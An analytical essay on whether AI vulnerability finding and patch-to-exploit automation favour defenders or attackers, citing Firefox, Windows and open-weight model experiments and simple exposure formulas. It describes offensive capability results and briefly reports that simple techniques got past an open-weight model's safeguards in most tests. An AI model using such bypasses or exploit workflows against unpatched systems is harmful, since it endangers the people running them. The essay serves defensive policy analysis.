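# Whether AI favours attackers or defenders: finding unknown software flaws versus exploiting disclosed ones

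## Known and unknown software flaws, and the path from discovery to an installed fix

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software that lets someone make it do something its owner does not allow, such as open another person's files or run a stranger's program. Attackers look for flaws to use and defenders look for flaws to remove, and AI systems built on large language models now do both. Google's Big Sleep agent reported previously unknown flaws in real software in 2024. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the published evidence, reports that by October 2025 AI agents could find, confirm and repair flaws in real software without human help. Models can also write working attacks on publicly known flaws. AI developers, security researchers and software maintainers disagree about whether these abilities leave computers safer or more exposed overall.

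Much of the disagreement rests on the distinction between zero-day and n-day vulnerabilities. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not yet know about, or that has no fix when somebody attacks it. An n-day is already public and usually has a fix, but remains on systems that have not installed it. A computer's owner can do little about a particular zero-day beyond taking general precautions. With an n-day, the difficulty is usually getting the fix installed.

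A proof of concept is an input that shows a vulnerability is real, for instance by crashing the program. An exploit goes further: it is code that uses the vulnerability to gain access or control.

### One flaw from mistake to repair

The vulnerability below is invented. It sits in an open-source library that reads image files, and many companies run programs that contain the library.

| Date | Event | Status | Who holds up the next step |
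|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March 2019 | A programmer introduces the mistake | Zero-day, unknown to anyone | Nobody |
| 12 January 2026 | A researcher finds it | Zero-day, known to the finder | Finder, 2 days |
| 14 January 2026 | The researcher reports it privately | Zero-day, known to the maintainer, no fix | Maintainer, 86 days |
| 10 April 2026 | The maintainer puts a fix into the public source code | N-day for anyone who reads the code | Maintainer, 20 days |
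| 30 April 2026 | The maintainer releases a new version | N-day | Operators, from here on |
| 5 May 2026 | The maintainer publishes an advisory | N-day, widely known | Operators |
| 10 June 2026 | Half of the machines run the new version | N-day on the other half | Operators |
| 15 November 2026 | Nine machines in ten run it | N-day on the last tenth | Operators |

The delays are realistic. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that pays researchers for their findings and passes them to vendors. They found that the median time from report to released fix had been between 96 and 119 days every year since 2016, a range that includes the invented maintainer's 106 days. The survey also cites a study of 8.4 million vulnerable machines, in which half had the fix after 27 days where updates installed silently and after 41 days where users had to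 act. In enterprises, a fix for the programs on employees' computers can take more than six months to reach 90% of machines. These figures come from different studies of different software, so the timeline as a whole is an illustration rather than an average.

The maintainer is the person, project or company responsible for the code, and has to confirm the report, write a fix, check that it breaks nothing else and release it. The operator is whoever runs the software. Operators can have practical reasons for delaying a fix. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) cites one study in which more than a tenth of security patches contained bugs, and another which found that a typical Windows user had to manage 14 separate update mechanisms.

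The private report in January is an example of coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maintainer privately and waits a fixed period, commonly 90 days, before publishing the details. (The finder in this invented example allows 120 days, as the Zero Day Initiative does.) The deadline gives the maintainer a reason to hurry, and secrecy keeps the flaw from attackers while the maintainer works on a fix. This assumes that nobody else independently finds the same flaw in the meantime, an event security researchers call rediscovery. The RAND Corporation estimated in 2017 that outsiders rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held zero-days in a year, a figure Lbath and colleagues cite. At the time of that estimate, finding flaws still took scarce human labour.

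Publication usually includes a CVE record, the public entry that gives a disclosed vulnerability its standard identifier. The disclosure lag is the time between discovery and publication, 113 days in this case. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming publicly visible and its installation on a given system. Here it starts on 10 April, when the repair appears in the source code, although operators cannot install it until 30 April. A machine updated on 10 June therefore has a patch gap of 61 days, 41 of which its operator could have avoided. Well-run projects also have a delay between the public repair and its release. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a study by the AI developer Anthropic, reports a median delay of 19 days for a set of recent fixes to the Firefox browser.

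The gap matters because a fix reveals the flaw it repairs. The fix changes the code at or near the mistake, so anyone who compares the old and new versions can see where the mistake was and usually what kind it was. This comparison also works on programs shipped without source code, although it takes more effort.

Sources define "zero-day" differently, which affects the statistics. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* applies the term to any vulnerability without a publicly released fix, though it says the name comes from the number of days the vendor has known about the flaw. Bilge and Dumitras count any attack that occurs before the vulnerability is publicly disclosed. An attack on the image library on 2 May, after the fix was released but before the advisory, would therefore be a zero-day attack under Bilge and Dumitras's definition but not under RAND's.

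### How quickly attacks came before AI

The time to exploit is the time from a vulnerability's publication or patch to the first observed attack, though sources differ on which events mark the start and end. Xiao and colleagues argue that exploits came slowly before capable AI because working backwards from a fix to an exploit required scarce specialists, which gave defenders time to update. They cite two well-known incidents and one set of statistics. The incidents show that operators often had weeks of warning, but I think Xiao and colleagues misread the statistics.

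WannaCry struck on 12 May 2017, 59 days after Microsoft had published the fix for the flaw it used. It was ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment. It reached more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) into its effects on England's National Health Service (NHS). The delay that mattered was the time operators took to install the fix. According to the report, the NHS's digital agency issued critical alerts in March and April telling health organisations to patch, but some had not done so by May.

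Citrix Bleed, a flaw in network equipment that companies use for remote access, is a less straightforward case. Citrix published the fix on 10 October 2023. On 25 October the security firm Assetnote published an analysis with a proof of concept, and observers then saw more scanning for vulnerable machines (Rapid7, 2023). This is the interval of about two weeks that Xiao and colleagues refer to, but it measures only the time until a public exploit appeared. Mandiant's *Citrix NetScaler ADC/Gateway* (2023) dates the first attacks to late August, well over a month before the fix, so the time to exploit, as usually defined, was negative. Some attackers used the flaw as a zero-day and others as an n-day. Even after a company installed the update, an intruder who had already taken over a user's session could keep it.

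The statistics come from Mandiant, a firm that investigates intrusions. In *Think Fast*, Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan (2020) examined 60 vulnerabilities from 2018 and 2019. Attackers first exploited 42% of them, or about 25, after a patch was out. They exploited 12% of the 60 within a week of the patch and another 15% within a month, so about 16 of the 25 were exploited within a month and about nine took longer. Xiao and colleagues instead write that 16 of these 25 n-days took a month or more to exploit. Their figure doesn't match even if the percentages are read as shares of the 25, since 18 would then have taken longer than a month. Metrick and colleagues stress how short the interval was, "often only hours or a few days", and warn that first attacks may have gone unnoticed.

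Fast exploitation is not new, but AI could change how many flaws attackers exploit quickly and how many people are able to do it.

Attacks on zero-days are harder to time, because nobody knows to look for them. Bilge and Dumitras, then at the security firm Symantec, had records of the program files that 11 million computers had downloaded since February 2008. Once a vulnerability was public and Symantec's antivirus products could recognise files that attacked it, the researchers searched the records for the first appearance of those files. They found 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had used before disclosure, 11 of which nobody had previously identified as zero-days. The attacks had run for between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, with a mean of 312 days and a median of eight months. For 15 of the 18 vulnerabilities, the attacks reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million machines.

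The number of attacks rose after disclosure by a factor of between 2 and 100,000. I would not rely on the upper figure, because Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads before disclosure and antivirus detections after it, so some of the rise may reflect better detection. Their durations are lower bounds, since an attack that began before February 2008 would look shorter than it was. The method covered only attacks on Windows machines running Symantec's products, and it missed 24 zero-days that the firm's analysts had listed, many because the attackers varied their files or hid the exploit in a document. Bilge and Dumitras also found that 42% of the vulnerabilities used in attacks of this kind were exploited within 30 days of disclosure, which fits the reading of Mandiant's figures that implies faster exploitation.

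A few attackers typically used a secret flaw against a few targets for months, and after it became public, many attackers used it against whoever had not updated. An AI system that finds secret flaws and one that speeds up attacks on public flaws therefore affect different victims, and there is no reason to assume that both help the same side.

### What it would mean for AI to favour one side

The offense-defense balance is, loosely, how easy it is to attack compared with how easy it is to defend. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists several meanings of the term, including how tempted states are to strike, how much each side spends, how much damage attacks do, and how much inconvenience defenders tolerate. Spending is a poor measure because published estimates of the cost of an offensive operation differ by six orders of magnitude. Lohn also argues that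 deciding which side is ahead today is of little use, because the aim is to move the balance toward defense either way, and that it is more useful to ask which way AI moves it.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, give that question an exact form. They write the attacker's expected success as a function of what each side puts in:

E[S] = F(A, D)

S measures an attacker's success, such as the number of zero-days the attacker holds. A is the attacker's investment and D is the defender's. If both investments rise while the ratio of A to D stays fixed, growth favours offence when the expected value of S, written E[S], rises, and defence when it falls. A better AI tool that both sides can use works like a rise in both investments. If it improves both sides equally, it favours offence when attackers achieve more than before and defence when they achieve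 less.

In practice, attackers and defenders seldom have equal access to AI models. Under a restricted release, a developer gives a capable model to chosen organisations before, or instead of, the public, which gives defenders a head start if they are the ones chosen. Anyone, including attackers, can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it without the developer's controls. A head start from restricted release is temporary, so it helps to distinguish it from an advantage that would remain even if both sides had equal access.

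For attackers, achieving more also has to mean carrying out more successful attacks, not finding more flaws or writing more exploits in a laboratory. The closest public measure is the number of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and the security firm VulnCheck list these when they have evidence of real attacks. The lists show which flaws attackers have used, but not how many victims they attacked through each one.

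People commonly argue that defenders gain most from AI in finding unknown flaws, because the owners of code can search it before anyone else does, and repairing a flaw removes it for every attacker. They also argue that attackers gain most once a flaw is disclosed, because a model can turn a published fix into an exploit within hours, while operators still take weeks to install the fix.

There are three rival views. The first is that automated discovery also helps attackers, who can run the same search and need only one flaw that defenders have missed or not yet fixed. The second is that repair capacity decides the outcome, because finding a flaw protects no one until it is fixed, and AI may produce findings faster than maintainers can deal with them. The third, which Garfinkel and Dafoe's model supports, is that better tools help attackers while both sides find only a small share of the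 flaws, and help defenders once they can find most of them.

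## The case that automated discovery favours defenders

Most of those who expect AI discovery to help defenders expect the benefit to come late. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that had found thousands of serious unknown flaws in widely used software. The company gave it only to selected companies and open-source developers, through Project Glasswing. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, a post by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) argue that language models will eventually "benefit defenders more than attackers". They expect defenders to direct resources more efficiently and to fix bugs before new code ships. But they expect the transition to be "fraught", and warn that attackers could gain the advantage in the short term if AI developers release such models carelessly.

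Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, is more confident. In *The zero-days are numbered*, also from April 2026, it predicts that defenders can finally find all the flaws in software like Firefox, because "the defects are finite". A week later, the security technologist Bruce Schneier agreed in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) that the technology favours defenders, assuming that they can write patches and get them to users quickly. Schneier on Security's *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) gives the advantage to "the defense eventually, probably", possibly after a few years of constant hacks. It predicts that phones, browsers and large internet services, which are easy to update, will benefit much more than cars, industrial equipment and household devices.

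Anthropic sells these models and Mozilla had early access to one, so both have some reason to be enthusiastic. Their forecasts are hard to check, but Mozilla has published a detailed account of the bugs it fixed.

### What the owner of the code can do

Software owners can search their code before anyone else sees it, test it on suitable systems and repair any flaws they find, whereas an attacker who finds the same flaw can only use it or sell it. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, Schneier (2026) considers discovery tools "even more valuable for defense" because a defender who patches a flaw denies it to attackers for good.

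Firefox is the best-documented example. In early 2026, Anthropic's researchers used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to search nearly 6,000 of the browser's source files. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* that the model found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the number it had fixed in all of 2025.

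Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes how Mozilla then built its own search system. Mozilla had tried older models, which read the code and pointed out suspicious passages, but they raised too many false alarms. In the new system the model also writes and runs a test, so it can discard any suspected flaw it cannot reproduce. Mozilla ran many copies in parallel, each searching one file, and connected the search to its process for removing duplicate reports, judging severity and releasing fixes.

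Throughout 2025 Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month. It fixed 60 to 70 in each of February and March 2026, and 423 in April. Mythos Preview found 271 of the April bugs in its initial evaluation, and outside researchers reported another 41. Mozilla found the remaining 111 itself, roughly a third with Mythos Preview, a third with other models and a third with older techniques. The bugs it has described publicly include one that was 15 years old and one that was 20 years old.

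These figures count bugs removed, and nobody knows how many attacks the fixes prevented. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high-severity, meaning that normal use of the browser could trigger them. It bases the rating on how the program crashes and generally doesn't build an exploit to confirm it. Firefox also runs websites in a sandbox, a restricted process that limits the damage a malicious page can do, so an attacker usually needs to combine several flaws.

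Mozilla's advantages over attackers were early access to the model, existing test systems, and more than 100 people who contributed code to the effort. Access to source code was not an advantage, because Firefox is open source. Owners of closed software have better access to their code than outsiders for now, but Schneier expects AI tools to become good enough to find flaws from the shipped product alone.

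Public records suggest that other owners have benefited too. Lbath and colleagues compared the first ten months of 2026 with the same months of 2025. Vendors and projects published 2.8 times as many CVE records about their own products, whereas that number had never grown by more than a factor of 1.3 in a year between 2019 and 2025. Records from third parties, such as independent researchers and programmes that pay for bug reports, grew by a factor of only 1.6. Because owners always had access to their code, Lbath and colleagues infer that they have gained the most from the new tools so far. However, the records show who published each flaw, and few name the tool that found it.

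Searching for flaws before release is potentially defenders' largest advantage, because a flaw that never ships has no patch gap. Most of the 2026 discoveries were in software already in use, where attackers can also learn from each fix what to look for. Mozilla plans to scan each change as programmers add it to the code.

A single repair can also protect a great many people. Firefox 148 delivered the fixes from Anthropic's first search to hundreds of millions of users. Schneier points out that attackers also benefit from scale, since one flaw in common software works against many targets. A repair protects only the machines that install it.

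Owners can sometimes block a whole kind of attack by changing the software's design. Researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox several times by tampering with shared objects in the browser's privileged process, so Mozilla locked those objects by default. Mozilla later found, in the logs of its AI searches, many attempts to escape the same way that the change had blocked.

In March 2026 Ben Asher and colleagues wrote that defenders had the advantage because Opus 4.6 was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. It had produced working exploits for the flaws it found in Firefox only twice in several hundred attempts, at a cost of about $4,000. A month later Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had succeeded 181 times in a repeat of the experiment. Both tests left out the sandbox and other protections of the real browser, but defenders can no longer count on models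 being poor at writing exploits. Software owners can still search their code early and repair the flaws they find, even if models are good at exploiting them.

### Fuzzing as a precedent

Carlini and colleagues compare AI discovery to fuzzing, which automatically runs a program on millions of random inputs to find ones that make it crash. When researchers first used fuzzers on a large scale, people worried that attackers would use them to find flaws faster, and they did. Fuzzing is now a routine part of defence, and the OSS-Fuzz project uses it to help secure important open-source software.

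This history shows that a tool available to both sides can mainly help defenders, but fuzzing still left many flaws undiscovered. Researchers have fuzzed the video library FFmpeg heavily and written papers on how to do it, yet Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw there that every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed. The flaw was not critical, and Carlini and colleagues think it would be difficult to exploit.

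*Vulnerabilities and exploits*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, explains why fuzzing fell short. Preparing each part of a program for fuzzing takes a lot of work, so many important projects have fuzzed only a small part of their code. Attackers can concentrate on the rest. The essay calls this sparse sampling. Each side examines a small part of the code and the two sides rarely find the same flaws, so attackers keep most of those they discover.

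AI models need much less preparation. Carlini and colleagues gave theirs a one-paragraph request to look for a vulnerability, and had it rank the files in each project so it could start with the most promising. The essay therefore predicts a move to dense sampling, in which defenders examine nearly everything and eventually leave attackers with no zero-days. If so, AI could help defenders more than fuzzing did, provided they find a very high share of the flaws.

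### How many flaws defenders have to find

A simple calculation shows how high that share has to be. Suppose that defenders find and fix a share d of all flaws, at random, and that an attacker holds k flaws. The chance that defenders have found all k is d multiplied by itself k times, or d^k. The attacker therefore keeps at least one with probability

P = 1 − d^k

| Share of flaws defenders fix | Attacker holds 1 | Attacker holds 5 | Attacker holds 20 |
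|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 97% | almost 100% |
| 75% | 25% | 76% | 99.7% |
| 90% | 10% | 41% | 88% |
| 99% | 1% | 5% | 18% |

If defenders fix 90% of flaws, an attacker who holds one flaw has a 10% chance of keeping it, but an attacker who holds five has a 41% chance of keeping at least one. Defenders would have to fix about 98% of flaws to reduce that 41% to 10%. Well-funded attackers with large stocks of zero-days would therefore be the last to lose them.

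*Vulnerabilities and exploits* gives a best guess that Mythos Preview, together with earlier models and techniques, found 70–80% of the severe flaws in the code it reviewed. If that is correct and the code's owners fix every flaw found, an attacker who had five severe flaws would still have a 67–83% chance of keeping at least one.

Layered defences improve the defender's odds. Suppose that an attack on a browser needs one flaw in the code that displays pages and another in the sandbox, and that the attacker holds five of each. If 90% of flaws are fixed, the chance that at least one of the five survives is about 41% for each type, so the chance that the attacker still has a usable pair is about 17%. This overstates the attacker's chances, because it assumes that any flaw of one type works with any flaw of the other.

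### When both sides use similar models

The formula also assumes that the flaws defenders find are unrelated to the ones the attacker holds. If both sides run the same model on the same code, they will probably find many of the same flaws. In the extreme case, defenders might find only the 30% of flaws that current models can find, which would still leave an attacker who relied on those models with none. In a milder case, overlap might raise the chance that defenders have found a given flaw held by the attacker from 90% to 98%. An attacker with five flaws would then have a 10% chance of keeping at least one, down from 41%.

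Attackers and defenders who use the same model will not find exactly the same flaws, because repeated runs produce different results. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for under $20,000 in total. One run, which cost less than $50, found a 27-year-old mistake that would let an outsider crash machines remotely, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. A defender who pays for only a few runs could miss a flaw that an attacker finds with the same model. Attackers can also search neglected code, or use a newer model than the one defenders used.

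When more than one person finds the same flaw, the period before a fix is more dangerous, because one of them may be an attacker. In October 2026, according to Lbath and colleagues, three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a programming language used for many websites, within six weeks. Attackers tried to exploit it before the agreed period of secrecy ended. Linux kernel maintainers now ask people to treat any bug they find with a language model as already public.

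Security researchers disagreed about how often different people independently find the same flaw long before AI. In a June 2004 mailing-list discussion, the security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that if only a well-meaning finder knows about a flaw and stays silent, there is no reason to expect any intrusions. Another participant, Thor Lancelot Simon, objected that in his experience different people tend to find the same bugs. Rescorla (2004), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, replied that this was an open question that needed more study.

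Later estimates vary widely. RAND's figure of 5.7% a year is for zero-days that their holders had kept private. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) studied more than 4,300 reported vulnerabilities in software such as the Chrome and Firefox browsers, and estimated that 15–20% were found independently more than once within a year. The difference may be partly because many people look for bugs in popular browsers.

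These rates give a rough idea of how many flaws exist. If every flaw were equally easy to find, the chance that others discover a particular flaw in a year would equal the share of all flaws they discover that year. A rate of 5.7% would mean that the total stock is about 17 or 18 times a year's discoveries, while 15–20% would mean five to seven times. Some flaws are much easier to find than others, and people tend to rediscover the easy ones, so the true stock could be considerably larger. The estimates also come from a time when people did most of the searching.

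### Whether flaws run out

Lbath and colleagues take the terms "sparse" and "plentiful" from Schneier. If flaws are sparse, each repair noticeably reduces what attackers could find. If they are plentiful, defenders can fix thousands and attackers will still find others. Schneier's optimistic scenario depends on the number of flaws, which he lists among the things nobody yet knows.

The older evidence is mixed. In the 2004 paper *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla looked for signs that years of finding and fixing flaws had improved software. From the data, he could not rule out that people kept finding flaws in a given program at a constant rate for long periods.

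*Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) examined 15 versions of OpenBSD over seven and a half years and found that the rate of reported flaws fell as the code aged, but only slowly. Code unchanged since the start of the study made up 61% of the final version, and 62% of the reported vulnerabilities dated from before the study. Ozment's earlier paper, *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), had predicted a faster decline, and he later asked readers to use the newer results. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* (Shi, Zou and colleagues) extended the OpenBSD data to 2020, added Firefox data from 2011 to 2020, and concluded that both had become less vulnerable with time.

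The 2026 discoveries seem to weaken that conclusion. OpenBSD still contained the 27-year-old flaw, and Mythos Preview's runs produced several dozen other findings. Firefox still contained hundreds of security bugs. A falling rate of reports can mean that few flaws remain, or that people have found most of what their current methods can detect.

The rate also depends on how many people are looking. In *Software Security Economics*, Neuhaus and Plattner (2012) examined 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla's software and found that the number of fixes changed in proportion to the number of people writing them. Similarly, Epoch AI cautions in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the surge in discoveries after Mythos Preview's release may be due as much to increased spending as to the model's ability.

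Public records from 2026 show no sign so far that old bugs are running out. From July to October, people reported 6 to 11 times as many severe bugs per month that were at least ten years old as in 2025, according to Lbath and colleagues. Most of this increase came from the general rise in reports, but the share of old bugs also grew by 6 to 9 percentage points. The figures cover only bugs whose age is known, which is the case for most Linux kernel records but only 2–3% of the others.

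A surge like this could happen even if flaws were scarce, because a much better tool would find many in old code at first. A clearer test is to search the same code repeatedly and see whether the number of new flaws falls. The data library curl comes close to this, because its maintainers had already used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview. Epoch AI reports that the new model found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. This suggests that careful owners can exhaust the flaws that current models can find, though curl is one of the most heavily audited projects in the world. Mozilla, with a much larger program, wrote in May that it had not yet found all of Firefox's hidden bugs.

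Even if old flaws run out, programmers keep adding new ones, so the total falls only while owners remove flaws faster than programmers introduce them. Shi and colleagues found that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors, and Schneier describes software that AI writes on demand as generally full of vulnerabilities. Mozilla warns in a footnote that AI-written code could become too complex for people to understand, and that bugs could then grow more complex as fast as the tools for finding them improve. Owners who scan every change before release would avoid much of this problem, but only if they can keep up with the repairs.

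## The case that faster exploitation of disclosed flaws favours attackers

The surge of fixes in 2026 gave attackers many more published changes to study. An attacker can use a fix to locate the flaw, but still has to understand the mistake and write an exploit. This used to take a specialist days or weeks, and models can now do it in hours, often for a few thousand dollars or less. Operators have no comparable way to speed up installing fixes. As Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) points out, they often have to test a fix before installing it to make sure it won't crash their systems, and many fixes require downtime.

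Xiao and colleagues conclude that the usual routine of monthly releases and gradual rollouts no longer works, and suggest that "N-hour" is now a more accurate name than "n-day". According to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, the security researcher Himanshu Anand also considers the 90-day coordinated disclosure period outdated, partly because someone who finds a flaw can no longer expect to be the only one who knows about it. That problem arises before a fix exists, whereas the n-day argument concerns attacks after the fix is public.

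In academic studies in 2024, language models exploited some disclosed flaws, but those models were far weaker than today's. The most detailed recent evidence comes from two experiments that Anthropic published in June 2026.

### Eighteen Firefox fixes

Xiao and colleagues chose Firefox partly because it is close to the best case for defenders. The browser downloads updates in the background, users only have to restart it, and Mozilla can release an urgent fix separately. If attackers have enough time to exploit disclosed flaws even in Firefox, they probably have enough time with most other software.

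The researchers took 18 security fixes from Firefox 148 and 149, all in the browser's JavaScript engine, which runs the programs in web pages and is where attacks on browsers most often begin. For each fix, they gave the model the source code change, the name of the affected component, Mozilla's severity rating, and working copies of the engine from before and after the fix. They withheld the test that Mozilla's programmers had written for the fix, the advisory, and the private bug report. The model had no internet access.

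The first task was to produce a proof of concept. An automatic grader ran each submission on both copies of the engine and accepted it only if the old copy crashed and the repaired one did not, which showed that the model had found the right flaw. Six models each had three attempts at each of the 18 fixes. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 2, Opus 4.8 on 11 and Mythos Preview on 14. Mythos Preview produced its first proof of concept in about 12 minutes and had 13 within 40 minutes, but the last took roughly three hours.

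The second task was to turn those crashes into exploits, again with three attempts each. To pass, an exploit had to read a random secret from a file the engine should never be able to reach, and it had to fail on the repaired copy. Mythos Preview wrote its first exploit in just under an hour and had eight after roughly 12 hours. Opus 4.8 wrote two, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 wrote one each, and the other two models wrote none.

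These times are somewhat optimistic because they are based on the fastest of three attempts on each flaw and on the assumption that work on all the flaws runs in parallel. Even so, fixes appeared in Mozilla's public source code a median of 19 days before their release. With that delay, an attacker who needed 12 hours would have had a working exploit more than 18 days before ordinary users could install the fix.

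The results also suggest that keeping bug reports secret protects users less than it used to. Mozilla normally keeps detailed reports private for several months after releasing a fix, to protect people who are slow to update. Mythos Preview worked out 14 of the 18 flaws from the fixes without those reports.

Opus 4.8 came close to Mythos Preview at causing crashes, but Mythos Preview wrote four times as many exploits. The researchers also gave the three best models 50 attempts at each flaw. Mythos Preview produced a proof of concept on every attempt for seven flaws, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so for only one.

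A larger set of browser flaws shows the same jump. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes ExploitBench, a test by academic researchers that uses 41 repaired flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The models receive the fix and a vulnerable copy of the engine. Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine's process on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did so with the same software setup, though one succeeded on two flaws with a proprietary setup.

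### Windows fixes without source code

Microsoft does not publish the source code of Windows, so anyone studying a fix has to compare the compiled programs from before and after it, which lack the names and structure that make source code readable. The second experiment tested whether this slows models down. It covered 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, that Microsoft fixed in January and February 2026, after the training data of every tested model ended. Each flaw let someone with an ordinary account on a computer take complete control of the machine.

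Xiao and colleagues gave the models what an attacker could have had on the day of the fix: the programs before and after the patch, Microsoft's public debugging information and advisory, and the output of standard tools that partly reconstruct source code and list the changes. Each model worked on a test machine running the vulnerable version. A grader ran each result on a fresh machine to confirm that it crashed the system or gained full control, and a second model checked for cheating.

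| Model | Proofs of concept, of 21 fixes | Exploits that gained full control |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 18 | 8 |
| Opus 4.8 | 15 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 13 | 0 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 0 |

Mythos Preview produced all 18 proofs of concept within six hours, at a total cost of about $2,200. According to Axios, the eight exploits cost about $15,700, or roughly $2,000 each, and the slowest took about 5.7 hours. Preparing the files with the standard tools took about two more hours. The lack of source code therefore did little to protect Windows from the strongest model, although it may have helped against Opus 4.8, which came close to a full exploit several times but never completed one.

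For comparison, Xiao and colleagues use Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates for organisations and that they consider relatively fast. Autopatch typically takes seven days to offer a fix to 90% of an organisation's devices, and it does not force a restart until day 11.

OpenAI has since reported results on a much larger scale. Its GPT-6 Cyber model reproduced 1,724 flaws in the Linux kernel and wrote 948 working exploits that gained extra privileges, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026).

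### What an attacker would still have to do

Neither of Anthropic's experiments reproduced a complete attack. The Firefox test ran the JavaScript engine as a standalone program, without the sandbox that an attacker would have to escape in the real browser. The Windows exploits work only for someone who can already run programs on the computer, for example after stealing an employee's password. In both cases the attacker would also have to find vulnerable targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

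The Firefox test also skipped an earlier step, which is identifying the security fixes. Mozilla publishes them alongside thousands of ordinary changes, and an attacker has to work out which changes repair a flaw. The model received only security fixes, each with a severity rating.

Xiao and colleagues write that a lone operator could turn a month of fixes into exploits in an afternoon "with no specialized expertise". Their experiments support the claim about speed better than the one about expertise, because security researchers built the test environments and graders, and the Firefox setup reused their earlier work with Mozilla. A novice would have to build a similar setup or find a model that could build it.

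Access was also an obstacle for attackers in June. Mythos Preview was still under restricted release, and Anthropic's public models had safeguards, which the researchers turned off for the tests. This protection has weakened since August, when the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that is also good at writing exploits. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but never worked on Claude models with safeguards on.

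Lbath and colleagues report that public records do not yet show attacks coming sooner after disclosure, so the case for a large advantage to attackers still rests mainly on laboratory results.

### An open-weight model against the complete browser

A test of GLM 5.3 in October 2026 removed several of these limits. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), a summary of work by the research group Epoch AI, describes an attempt to imitate an unsophisticated hacker. The test targeted the complete browser in each of the six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October.

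KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), a German news report, describes the setup in more detail. The model received a version of Firefox, a few simple tools and all information public on the day that version was released. The researchers told it to look for security fixes that Mozilla had added to the source code but not yet released, and gave it no further help. Mozilla describes such fixes as ordinary improvements, so the model had to recognise them itself. To succeed, it had to build a web page that read a file from a visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker without the visitor clicking anything.

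GLM 5.3 succeeded against all six versions, with computing costs of about $1,000 per version. It had up to 48 hours for each, and its fastest success took 12 hours. No provider's safeguards stopped it, although the researchers described the task as a security exercise.

The $1,000 covers only the successful run, in an environment that already worked. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox research, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. An attacker would not need to repeat all of that, but the first attack would probably cost well over $1,000.

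The attacks on the most recent versions also depended on a second, unpublished flaw. The public fix gave the model a way into the browser, and it used the second flaw, a zero-day, to get past the remaining protections. These attacks show that finding unknown flaws and exploiting disclosed ones can work together, and that a defender can sometimes stop an n-day attack by repairing a different flaw. The researchers reported the second flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October, and they expect the fix to make future attacks of this kind harder. The six successes are not independent results, because the attacks on the latest versions shared that flaw.

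The researchers spent about another $100,000 on similar attempts against Chrome, all of which failed. They do not consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. The failures do show that the Firefox result does not automatically apply to other well-defended software. Ament and colleagues make no claim about the overall balance between attackers and defenders.

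### How earlier exploits change exposure

The harm from a faster exploit depends on how many machines are still vulnerable when it arrives. Suppose that half of the remaining vulnerable machines install the fix in every period of h days. The share still vulnerable t days after release is then

U(t) = 2^(−t/h)

If the patching half-life h is 14 days, 50% of the machines are still unpatched when an exploit arrives on day 14, compared with 98% when it arrives after half a day.

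The number of vulnerable machines on the first day of an attack is only part of the risk, because some remain vulnerable for months. A fuller measure is the average time that a machine spends vulnerable after the exploit exists. Adding up U(t) from the day T on which the exploit arrives gives

Exposure = (h / ln 2) × 2^(−T/h)

where ln 2 is about 0.693. The result is in machine-days per machine: one machine-day is one vulnerable machine for one day while an exploit exists. If the exploit exists before the release, every machine is also vulnerable for each day of waiting, and those days have to be added.

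| When the exploit is ready | Remaining machines halve every | Vulnerable when the exploit is ready | Exposure, machine-days per machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days after release | 14 days | 50% | 10.1 |
| Half a day after release | 14 days | 98% | 19.7 |
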